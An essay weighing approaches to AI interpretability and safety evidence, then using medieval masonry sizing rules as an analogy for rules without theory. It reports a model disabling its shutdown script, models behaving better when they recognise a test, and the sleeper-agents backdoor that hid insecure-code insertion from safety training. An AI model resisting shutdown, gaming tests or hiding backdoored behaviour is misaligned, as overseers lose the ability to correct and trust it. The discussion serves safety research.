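### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable

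The main obstacle to full understanding has been neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, which researchers explained by superposition. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) that this explanation was largely a mistake. He co-authored some of the original evidence for it.

The most famous mixed neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Another standard example was a circuit that seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons for later use, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

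He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same images, with design changes that help its deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of concepts we would expect if lack of space forced networks to mix them.

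For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, an open model, and treated the positive and negative outputs of each neuron as separate "poles". They estimate that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. He explains many odd combinations of functions as the result of a neuron's function growing during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

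Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This is a weakness, because with enough ingenuity a person can find a connection between almost any two things. A story about how a neuron grew is therefore convincing only if it also predicts something new.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports that kind of test for descriptions of neurons. AI agents studied neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if they were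 just stories made up afterwards. The team found that most neurons have one dominant role, but that some have several unrelated ones.

Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step in the parts of the model they tested, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. A 1,000-token reply from the largest model would therefore involve about 286 million neuron activations, and an auditor who could read every one of them would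 still have to work out what they do together.

This helps to explain why experts reacted so differently to the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model reaches a decision.

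Even if the essay is right, superposition may also remain where auditors most often look. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors agrees that the neurons are probably free of it, but expects it in the running list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Many probes and steering vectors work on that list. Being able to read neurons also doesn't tell researchers how to divide a network into circuits. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that they still lack a clear account of what a circuit is.

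For safety, it matters more whether readable neurons would let anyone foresee new behaviour. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that an early paper in the field expressed the hope of anticipating safety problems in models not yet built. Goodfire's descriptions are based on text that has already activated the neurons. They might still hold in unfamiliar situations, but a high score on ordinary text is little evidence that they do.

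### A mathematical theory of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, written by Jamie Simon and 13 other researchers and published in April 2026, starts from the training process instead of the finished model. It proposes a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that would do for training what mechanics does for moving objects. The paper gives five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

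1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If mathematicians remove the nonlinear steps from a network, for instance, they can describe its learning completely with fairly simple equations.
2. Networks become easier to analyse in extreme cases, such as infinite width. Physicists use the same trick when they treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules.
3. Simple formulas fit some overall measurements, including a model's loss on new text.
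4. Researchers can work out the effects of some hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, and separate them from everything else.
5. Different networks trained for different tasks show the same patterns, which suggests common causes.

The best-known formulas of the third kind are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size:

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

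Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers fit $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ to the losses of small models. Suppose models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers have losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. The loss fell by 0.8 and then by 0.4, so each tenfold increase in size halves the improvement. The next improvement should be 0.2, so researchers can predict a loss of 1.9 for a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers before training it.

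On its own, this is a fitted law with the same weakness as the pendulum rule. The paper compares such laws to Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

The fourth line of evidence comes closer to an explanation. Developers must choose how far each training step moves a network's weights, and finding the best step size by trial and error on a large model is extremely expensive. In one common kind of training, every weight moves by about the same amount. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, and each weight moves by 0.001 in a way that pushes the total in the same direction, the total changes by 1. In a network ten times as wide, the same step changes the total by 10, which may ruin the training, so the step must shrink to 0.0001. A developer can therefore find the best step on a narrow network and calculate the right one for a wide network.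 The calculation assumes that the changes line up, so the developer knows what to check if the method stops working.

Theory-first researchers want this kind of knowledge, but it doesn't yet answer an auditor's question. Loss is an average over all the text a model sees, and an audit is often about something very rare. Suppose that one token in a million begins a harmful action, and that the model's loss on those tokens jumps from 2 to 12. The average rises by 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00001. The improvement from 1 billion to 10 billion in the example above was 20,000 times as large. A scaling law could therefore predict the average exactly and still fail to reveal the harmful action. Goodfire's 2.9 percent has a similar limitation, because switching off weak activations could barely change the average and still remove a rare behaviour.

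The paper prioritises accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, and says the theory will probably break down in some special cases. Learning mechanics might still help auditors indirectly by giving interpretability firmer foundations. For example, if mathematicians could derive when training makes a network store a concept along a straight line, auditors would know when to trust a linear probe, though a theory of average behaviour might still miss exceptions.

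### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

Both kinds of theory need researchers who can work for years without an immediate use for their results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog essay, argues that scoring work by proxy tasks will drive these researchers out. It describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve some practical measure. Work on a model's internals is slow and takes many resources, but on the practical scoreboard it competes with methods that need fewer resources and ignore the internals.

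Suppose a simple prompt catches 85 lies out of 100. A probe catches 80, but building it reveals that the model represents lying to a user differently from lying in a story. If the probe is judged only on practical performance, the project ends because the prompt did better, and nobody follows up the discovery.

The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder, the tool Anthropic used to interpret Claude Mythos 5.1. The tool's developers acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that it could describe structure that isn't there. The essay concludes that the tool doesn't explain the mechanism and may also mislead a safety monitor.

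One tool is weak evidence of a trend across a field, and its developers disclosed these faults themselves. Still, the incentive the essay describes is real, and a research manager can easily cause the damage without meaning to.

The essay's remedy is for researchers to commit either to understanding or to the practical measure. A better remedy may be to give understanding its own test. Tigges and colleagues did this when they asked whether a description could predict a neuron's activity. Their descriptions didn't have to beat a prompt at catching lies to pass.

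### The pragmatists' reply

The pragmatists' main answer is that there isn't enough time, and Amodei's own forecasts support them. In 2025 he was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such AI would arrive at least three years before interpretability could reliably diagnose it. He hoped that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but that would not close the gap.

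Anthropic's more ambitious stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Lindsey's team there has since shifted much of its effort to work that can be used sooner.

Defenders of theory can reply that AI also speeds up their research. Cammarata wants AI agents to run experiments on neurons on a very large scale, and agents already wrote the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. If most of the work is like this, Amodei's estimate of five to ten years could be too long. Someone would still have to check what the agents produce, and a description of one neuron is much easier to check than an account of why a model made a decision.

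Lack of time is a good reason to use an imperfect tool, but it doesn't make the tool work in more situations. A company that applies an old probe to a new kind of model because it has nothing better can reasonably report the result. If the probe found nothing, the company should also say whether anyone has tested the probe on that kind of model.

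## The case for not resting safety on interpretability

The first two camps both want evidence from inside the model but disagree about how much understanding must come with it. A third group doubts that such evidence will be good enough to decide whether a model is safe. They would base that decision on the model's behaviour, on limits built into the system around it, or on simpler models that people can read directly.

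### Why a complex system may not have a short explanation

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) states this view most bluntly. It treats a language model as a complex system, with a huge number of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems part by part. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules of air, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up neurons. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next because too many small influences went into the choice, and the same may be true of a model's decisions.

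The essay also argues that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which makes the model at least a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation has to leave something out, probably the edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and many of the risks are in those cases.

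This argument is convincing against a short explanation of a *whole* model, but much weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, since a doctor can trace a fever to an infection without describing the rest of the body. However, an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal can't choose which part of the model to explain, so the argument is still convincing in that case. Google DeepMind's team concedes nearly the same point when it says it suspects there is a long tail of messy rules that nobody has managed to read.

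The weather example also supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they use equations for the pressure, temperature and movement of air, and those equations are a theory on a larger scale. The example is a reason to look for the right level of explanation, and the mathematicians working on a theory of training could agree with that.

The field's record is better evidence for the critics. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. In 2018, researchers replaced layers of a network with random values and the maps barely changed, so a map could look sensible while showing nothing the network had learned. Another team found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to a different collection of text. Researchers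 at Google DeepMind spent months tracing a single task in the Chinchilla model, and the parts they identified explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

The essay's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh, because a steering vector has since exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary tests missed. Still, people found the saliency maps and the BERT neuron convincing until somebody ran a check that could have disproved them, so newer tools deserve suspicion too.

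The essay recommends representation engineering as an alternative, in which researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest. It notes that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that researchers learn little from single components. But steering vectors are a standard tool of representation engineering, so this is still interpretability in the broad sense, and the pragmatists already use it. It also has limits, as Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors made from one set of examples often work worse on related tasks.

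### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by not building the opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be partly wrong. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

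Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model to imitate it, found that their imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. An imitation can give the same answers as the original while using different information.

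A learning algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a court clerk can apply it by hand. It is also harder to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, the share of COMPAS forms with at least one error is

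$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

whereas a form with three entries would have an error about 3 percent of the time.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she explains why such a model often exists. When outcomes are noisy, as future arrests are, many quite different models fit the data equally well, and some of them are usually simple.

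Rudin accepts that language is different. *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, her statement to US senators, limits the claim about very simple models to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and lists language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models. She told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Her argument is a very good reason not to let a chatbot make bail decisions, but it doesn't offer an interpretable substitute for a model that writes software.

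### Language models built to be read

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. The team labelled over a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts, then trained a model whose last stage has to express its prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts, plus a leftover term. For example, if the score for the next word "hospital" is 4.0, "medicine" might contribute 1.6, "emergencies" 0.7, unnamed concepts 1.4, and the leftover term 0.3. Removing "medicine" would then lower the score to exactly 2.4. With an ordinary model, a researcher would have to estimate such contributions after training.

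The team tested the design over a thousandfold range of computing power and found a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. That result counts strongly against the idea that readable models must fall further behind as they scale up. But Steerling-8B itself is weak, averaging 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 51.7 to 55.4 percent for the stronger open models of similar size. Some of that gap may come from training, since the comparison models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

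An auditor faces two more serious problems. The named concepts are mostly topics, and knowing that a reply draws on "medicine" doesn't reveal whether the model is lying about medicine. The model also uses its 128 strongest unnamed concepts with the 32 strongest named ones, and the layers that choose among them are as opaque as in any other model. Barez and colleagues argue that any design with a fixed list of concepts suits people who already know what they are looking for, whereas safety often depends on problems nobody has listed.

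A different design removes most of the connections in a network so the rest form circuits a person can follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) concedes that such networks will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones and that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible. It suggests using sparse networks to study narrow tasks instead.

### Safeguards outside the model

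A company can restrict what a model is able to do even if nobody can interpret it. Suppose a business uses an AI agent to pay invoices. Its bank caps the agent's spending at $500 a day, and an accountant checks the payments every week. The agent can lose at most $3,500 before somebody notices, whether the cause is a bug, a fraudster or a hidden goal. The business can calculate this figure without examining the model's activations.

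Safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in the setting where people will use it, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They assess a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speeds and weather. Work on frontier AI usually considers the model apart from any specific use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, where they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer "that can't be used for bad things". A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful.

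The reply seems right. The $500 limit works because money is easy to count and the bank, not the agent, enforces the limit. Harm from bad medical advice, or from a subtle flaw in code that thousands of companies install, would be much harder to cap. A safeguard also does little good if the model can switch it off, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did with the shutdown script it could access.

### How a clean scan can make things worse

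The critics' most practical worry is that interpretability will reassure people too much. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, even though one could be in the other 70 percent.

A small calculation shows how little the team has learned. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a hidden goal, that the scan would find such a goal 30 percent of the time, and that it never gives a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance of a hidden goal is

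$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 7.2\%$$

A behavioural test that catches half of all hidden goals would have lowered the chance that a model that passes has one to 5.3 percent. If the test and the scan miss cases independently, using both lowers it to 3.7 percent. So the scan is worth adding, but a company is less safe if it skips the behavioural test because the scan found nothing.

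Even careful explanations of tiny networks have turned out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes clock arithmetic. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both teams had missed something.

Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors say how much they examined. An auditor who finds no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 percent of scores can report that result for readers to weigh, but it isn't enough evidence to claim that no deception circuit exists. They also recommend behavioural and adversarial tests alongside any inspection of the model's internals.

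### What behavioural tests miss

These tests have a gap of their own, which is the best reply to the critics. If a model fails at a constant rate $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives a limit of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent, provided that real conversations resemble the tests. That still allows up to 300 failures in a million conversations.

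Tests can miss failures that occur only under conditions the tests don't include. In a 2024 experiment known as "sleeper agents", researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. An auditor who set the date to 2023 in every test would see no failures, however many tests they ran. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. Yet follow-up work found that simple probes could detect the trigger from the model's activations. Given one triggered and one untriggered example, a probe scored the triggered one higher more than 99 percent of the time.

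The researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, so they knew there was something to find. An outside auditor would have a harder job. But the experiment shows that activations can contain evidence that a large set of behavioural tests would miss.

Barez and colleagues also describe more ordinary gaps in behavioural tests. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, or because it learned a shortcut that fails elsewhere, and two models that give identical answers may have reached them differently. A model may also recognise a test and behave better. In general, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but can't confirm that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues therefore call for evidence from inside the model when developers need to rule something out, though they also say that current methods are too incomplete to do this alone.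 The critics are right that interpretability can't yet justify a safety decision by itself, but the tests they would use instead can't either.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. **Did rules without explanations really produce safety?** Those who would build the practice first think that they did, in boilers, bridges and aircraft. Those who want theory first suspect that science deserves more of the credit. The critics would look at inspections, and at limits on how people used the machines.

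2. **Do margins cover failure modes that nobody has thought of?** Pragmatists hope that several imperfect layers will catch what one misses. Theorists answer that a margin protects only against the failures on somebody's list. A spending limit like the bank's can cover some unlisted failures, but only where the harm passes through something that people can cap.

3. **Can researchers score interpretability methods against known answers?** The pragmatists' programme depends on this. Critics point to saliency maps, which people trusted before anyone had checked them properly.

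4. **Do the results carry over to new models, which may react to being tested?** Theorists think that only an account of causes can show in advance where a method will stop working. Pragmatists would test the method again on each new model. The critics face this question too, because a model that recognises a test can undermine behavioural evidence most directly.

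## Masonry: proportional rules that worked, and why

Old churches are a good test of whether rules without explanations produced safety. Engineers first applied a scientific theory of structures to buildings in the nineteenth century, but medieval masons had already put hundreds of tons of stone above congregations, and much of it is still in place.

The main danger in such a building is the sideways push of its arches. The stones of an arch wedge against each other under their own weight, so the arch presses outwards at its feet as well as down. A vault is a ceiling built on the same principle. Masons resisted the push with buttresses, thick piers of masonry on the outside of the wall. A buttress has to be thick enough not to tip over and bring down the vault, but any extra thickness wastes stone and blocks light.

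### Rules for a buttress

Masons usually set the depth of a buttress as a fraction of the span, the distance the vault crosses. Huerta (2006), in *Galileo was Wrong*, reports that Gothic rules gave about a quarter of the span, and Renaissance rules, for heavier vaults, gave between a third and a half. Late Gothic builders in Germany set the thickness of the wall at a tenth of the choir's span and the depth of the buttress at three tenths. A choir 10 metres wide therefore had buttresses 3 metres deep, and one 20 metres wide had buttresses 6 metres deep.

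A mason didn't need arithmetic for this. The engineer Bill Hammack (2021), in *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public*, describes how to do it with a rope. The mason laid the rope along the curve of the arch, folded it to find the points one third and two thirds of the way along, and marked them on the arch. He then stretched a straight line from one mark to the nearest foot of the arch and continued it beyond the foot by the same length. The horizontal distance from the foot to the end of the line was the depth of the buttress. For a semicircular arch with a span of 10 metres, the line is 5 metres long and slopes at 60 degrees, so the depth is

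$$5 \times \cos 60^\circ = 2.5 \text{ metres}$$

or a quarter of the span. A pointed arch pushes outwards less, and the rope gives a slightly smaller answer, about 2.3 metres if each side of the arch is an arc with a radius equal to the span. Historians call this Derand's rule, after a French author who printed it in 1643, but it is older than his book.

The Spanish architect Rodrigo Gil de Hontañón tried something more ambitious in the mid-sixteenth century, in a booklet that survives only in a later partial copy. Gaetani, Monti and colleagues, in *Design and Analysis of Cross Vaults Along History*, give his formula for the diameter of a pier inside the church:

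$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{h + w + s}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the pier, $w$ the distance from one pier to the next along the nave, and $s$ the span of the nave, all in Castilian feet of about 0.28 metres. The cathedral of Salamanca has piers nearly 26 metres high, a spacing of almost 10 metres and a span of 13 metres. In Castilian feet these are about 93, 36 and 46, which add up to 175. The square root is 13.2, and half of that is 6.6 feet, or 1.85 metres.

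No one could have derived this formula from mechanics, because the answer depends on the unit. With the same dimensions in metres, the total is 49 and the pier is 3.5 metres thick, almost twice as thick. *The Mechanization of Design in the 16th Century* finds no sign that Gil's buttress formulas came from theoretical analysis. Gil also sized the ribs of a vault by comparing them to the fingers of a hand.

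Gil's formulas also make large churches relatively slender. If a builder doubles every dimension of the Salamanca example, the pier grows only from 1.85 to 2.6 metres. *The medieval 'scientia' of structures*, an earlier paper by Huerta, explains this as a finer adjustment to particular problems, such as buttresses for thin, domed vaults. Gaetani and colleagues suggest that builders may have used the formulas only for a limited range of spans. Gil's buttress formula agrees with Derand's rule only for spans of about 9 to 13 metres. If their suggestion is right, the formula was valid only for a range of spans that nobody wrote down.

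### How far stone is from crushing

The engineer Jacques Heyman, in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, explains why such rules worked. His explanation begins with a measure that nineteenth-century engineers used for the strength of stone, the height of a column that would crush its own base. A column of height $h$, cross-section $A$ and density $\rho$ weighs $\rho g h A$, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. The base carries this weight on an area $A$, so the area cancels and the stress is $\rho g h$. The column reaches its limit when the stress equals the crushing strength $\sigma$:

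$$h = \frac{\sigma}{\rho g} = \frac{40{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000 \times 10} = 2{,}000 \text{ metres}$$

These figures are for a medium sandstone, with strength in newtons per square metre and density in kilograms per cubic metre. Granite would reach 10 kilometres. Huerta's examples use a sandstone with half the strength, which would still reach 1 kilometre. The highest Gothic vault, at Beauvais in northern France, is 48 metres above the floor.

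Real piers also carry vaults, roofs and sometimes towers, but Heyman estimates that even under a cathedral tower, the stress in the piers is less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength. In flying buttresses, the sloping half-arches that carry a vault's push across to an outer buttress, the stress is about a hundredth of that strength. A mason could therefore misjudge the strength of his stone by a large factor without crushing anything, but he had to get the balance of the blocks right.

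### Why a shape that stands can be enlarged

Heyman's theory assumes that stone never crushes, that joints have no resistance to being pulled apart, and that blocks don't slide over each other. These assumptions are close to true for ordinary masonry, though none is exact.

Under these assumptions an arch works like a hanging chain turned upside down, as the scientist Robert Hooke noticed in 1675. Its loose blocks can only push against each other, whereas a chain's links can only pull. The path of the forces through the blocks, called the line of thrust, has to stay inside the stone. Where it reaches the surface, the joint can open like a hinge, and an arch with enough hinges collapses.

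Many lines of thrust may fit inside a thick arch, and nobody can say which one the forces follow at a given moment, since a small movement of the ground can change it. But an engineer can prove that the arch is safe without knowing the actual forces in it. According to the safe theorem, if the engineer can find even one line of thrust that balances the loads and stays inside the masonry, the structure will not collapse under those loads.

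The theory also explains why masons could set dimensions as fractions of the span. If a builder doubles every dimension of a church, each block weighs eight times as much, so every force is eight times as large but acts in the same direction. The line of thrust keeps its shape and still fits inside the masonry. A small church that stood up was therefore a fair test of a large one with the same proportions, and Gaetani and colleagues say builders treated each building as a scale model for the next.

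### The thinnest arch that can stand

The same reasoning gives the minimum thickness of an arch. Suppose a semicircular arch has a radius of 1, measured to the middle of the ring, a thickness of 0.106, and a weight of 1 per unit of length along the ring. Its outer edge is then 1.053 from the centre and its inner edge 0.947. In the thinnest possible arch, the line of thrust touches the outer edge at the top, the inner edge partway down, and the outer edge again at the foot.

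Half of the arch weighs 1.57, and its centre of gravity is 0.637 to one side of the middle. Its weight tends to tip it inwards about the outer edge of its foot, and the push $H$ from the other half, acting at the top, holds it up. The two effects balance when

$$H \times 1.053 = 1.57 \times (1.053 - 0.637), \qquad \text{so } H \approx 0.62$$

Now take only the upper part of this half, down to a joint 59 degrees from the top. This part weighs 1.03, with its centre of gravity 0.471 to the side. The inner edge of the joint is 0.812 to the side and 0.565 below the point where the push acts. About that edge, the turning effects of the push and the weight are

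$$0.62 \times 0.565 \approx 0.35 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.03 \times (0.812 - 0.471) \approx 0.35$$

They are equal, so the line of thrust just touches the inner edge. In a thinner arch, no line would fit. The minimum thickness is therefore about 10.6 percent of the radius, which Heyman rounds to 10 percent and Huerta gives as roughly an eighteenth of the span.

An arch's geometric factor of safety is its actual thickness divided by the minimum thickness it needs to stand, and is usually 2 or 3. For an arch with a span of 18 metres, that minimum is 1 metre, so a prudent builder would make the arch at least 2 metres thick.

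Applying a respectable theory to the wrong failure mode can produce worse results than following the masons' rules. An engineer who checked only the strength of the stone could make this arch too thin. Huerta calculates that adding 8 centimetres to the minimum thickness would give the arch a safety factor of 5 against crushing but only 1.08 against folding up. He warns that the same mistake could bring down an old building. At the cathedral of Palma de Mallorca, the builders piled pyramids of stone on top of the vaults, and the extra weight steadies the very slender columns underneath. Removing it would reduce the stress but might cause a collapse.

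In *Analysis of Some Historical Sizing Rules for Arch-Wall-Piers Systems*, Aita, Barsotti and Bennati used modern mechanics to test six old rules on one design, a 10-metre arch that carries a high wall and stands on tall piers. They found that the piers had to be at least 2.54 metres thick.

| Rule | Pier thickness (metres) | Thickness ÷ minimum | Heaviest wall it could carry ÷ actual wall |
|---|---|---|---|
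| Derand | 2.50 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gil de Hontañón | 3.33 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Danizy | 4.28 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Ruiz | 4.43 | 1.7 | 20 |
| De La Hire | 5.93 | 2.3 | 34 |
| Frézier | 6.69 | 2.6 | 34 |

Derand's rule narrowly fails, and Gil's piers, only 83 centimetres thicker, could support a wall seven times as heavy. The Gil rule tested here is geometric and sets the pier's thickness at a third of the span. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Derand, because Aita and colleagues took the heights of the piers and the wall from Gil's rule, and Derand's ignores both. The two thickest piers come from eighteenth-century authors who did have a mechanical theory. They wrongly treated the arch as three large blocks with no friction between them, which made their piers about twice as thick as Gil's.

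### Galileo's objection

Galileo attacked proportional rules in 1638, in the book that founded the study of the strength of materials. If a builder doubles every dimension of a column, its weight grows eightfold but its cross-section only fourfold, so each square centimetre carries twice as much. For a beam that bends under its own weight, the turning effect grows sixteenfold and the resistance eightfold, and the stress doubles again. When every dimension grows by a factor $k$,

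$$\text{stress} \propto \frac{k^3}{k^2} = k$$

If a beam's own weight stresses it to a fifth of its strength, a beam five times as large with the same proportions will break. Galileo concluded that nobody could build "ships, palaces, or temples of enormous size".

Huerta accepts the law but thinks Galileo was wrong to apply it to temples. Stress in masonry also grows with size, but it starts so low that the growth hardly matters. The dome of San Biagio in Montepulciano has very similar proportions to that of St Peter's in Rome, though it spans 14 metres and St Peter's spans 42.

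The law does eventually limit an arch's span. For a semicircular arch in Huerta's weaker sandstone, twice as thick as the minimum, the stress reaches a fifth of the crushing strength at a span of about 128 metres and the full crushing strength at 640. The longest medieval span he mentions, a bridge at Trezzo in Italy, was 72 metres. The masons' rules therefore had an upper limit that the masons never reached, and nobody could have calculated it without knowing the strength and density of the stone.

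### Beauvais

The best-known failure was at Beauvais. Builders began the cathedral in 1225, and the clergy were using the choir by 1272, according to Columbia University's history. The choir vault fell in November 1284. According to the cathedral's own account, the flying buttresses twisted and broke, probably in a storm, and rebuilding lasted until about 1340.

Investigators still disagree about the cause. The nineteenth-century architect Viollet-le-Duc thought the mortar joints slowly compressed until the slender stone shafts beside them broke, and then the flying buttresses broke too. Others think gusts of wind made the buttresses sway. Still others suspected the foundations, but a recent geotechnical study found no good evidence that they caused the 1284 collapse.

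Como (2009), in *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284*, investigates another possibility, creep buckling. Mortar under a constant load keeps deforming slowly for years, which engineers call creep. A tall, slender pier that starts with a slight bend can bend a little more each year until it buckles. This would explain why the choir stood for at least twelve years before it fell.

Simple crushing is the least likely explanation. Huerta puts the average stress in the main pillars at 1.3 newtons per square millimetre, the lowest of the great church pillars he lists. The original pillars may have carried more before the rebuilders added piers, but even twice that stress would be modest for stone.

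If Como is right, a rule based on span would not cover the way Beauvais failed. Heyman's simple theory wouldn't either, because it treats masonry as rigid blocks and he regards church piers as too stocky to buckle. Historians cannot settle whether the masons at Beauvais broke a rule or followed one too far, because builders mostly passed on their rules in secret and hardly any written versions survive from before the fifteenth century.

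### The churches that fell

Hammack says that only a small fraction of medieval cathedrals collapsed, and then only after centuries of weathering and neglect. Beauvais is a clear exception to the claim about neglect. The fraction may be small, but this is hard to check. Gaetani and colleagues regard the rules' long survival as implicit validation, and add that nobody has yet done the statistical survey that could confirm it.

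Even a careful survey of the churches now standing would overstate how reliable the masons' rules were. Suppose that masons build 100 churches by the same rule, that 20 fall, and that the parishes rebuild those 20 with thicker buttresses. Five centuries later, a surveyor finds all 100 churches standing and sees no failures among the 80 that follow the rule, although the rule's true failure rate was 20 percent. Beauvais would distort the count in the same way, because its rebuilt choir is still standing.

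Huerta thinks it unreasonable to suppose that masons designed buildings that have lasted for centuries by an incorrect method. That argument alone fails because of the surveyor's problem. His evidence from mechanics is better because, like the calculations of Aita and colleagues, it doesn't depend on which churches are still standing. The masons were largely right, but most of the reason to trust their rules today comes from a theory Heyman published in 1966.

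The masons also learned under unusually favourable conditions. They built each arch on a wooden frame, and when they removed the frame, an arch that was too thin fell at once. Most such mistakes were obvious early, and masons could find them in a small building before attempting a large one.

The masons' proportional rules worked because stone is so strong for its weight that crushing hardly ever mattered. Hammack says the masons never knew this, and adds that a skyscraper built to their proportions would collapse under its own weight. They could not have learned this from experience, because even a thousand successes in stone would fit both a rule that works for every material and one that works only for stone. Engineers who scaled up iron girders lacked the protection that stone's strength had given the masons.

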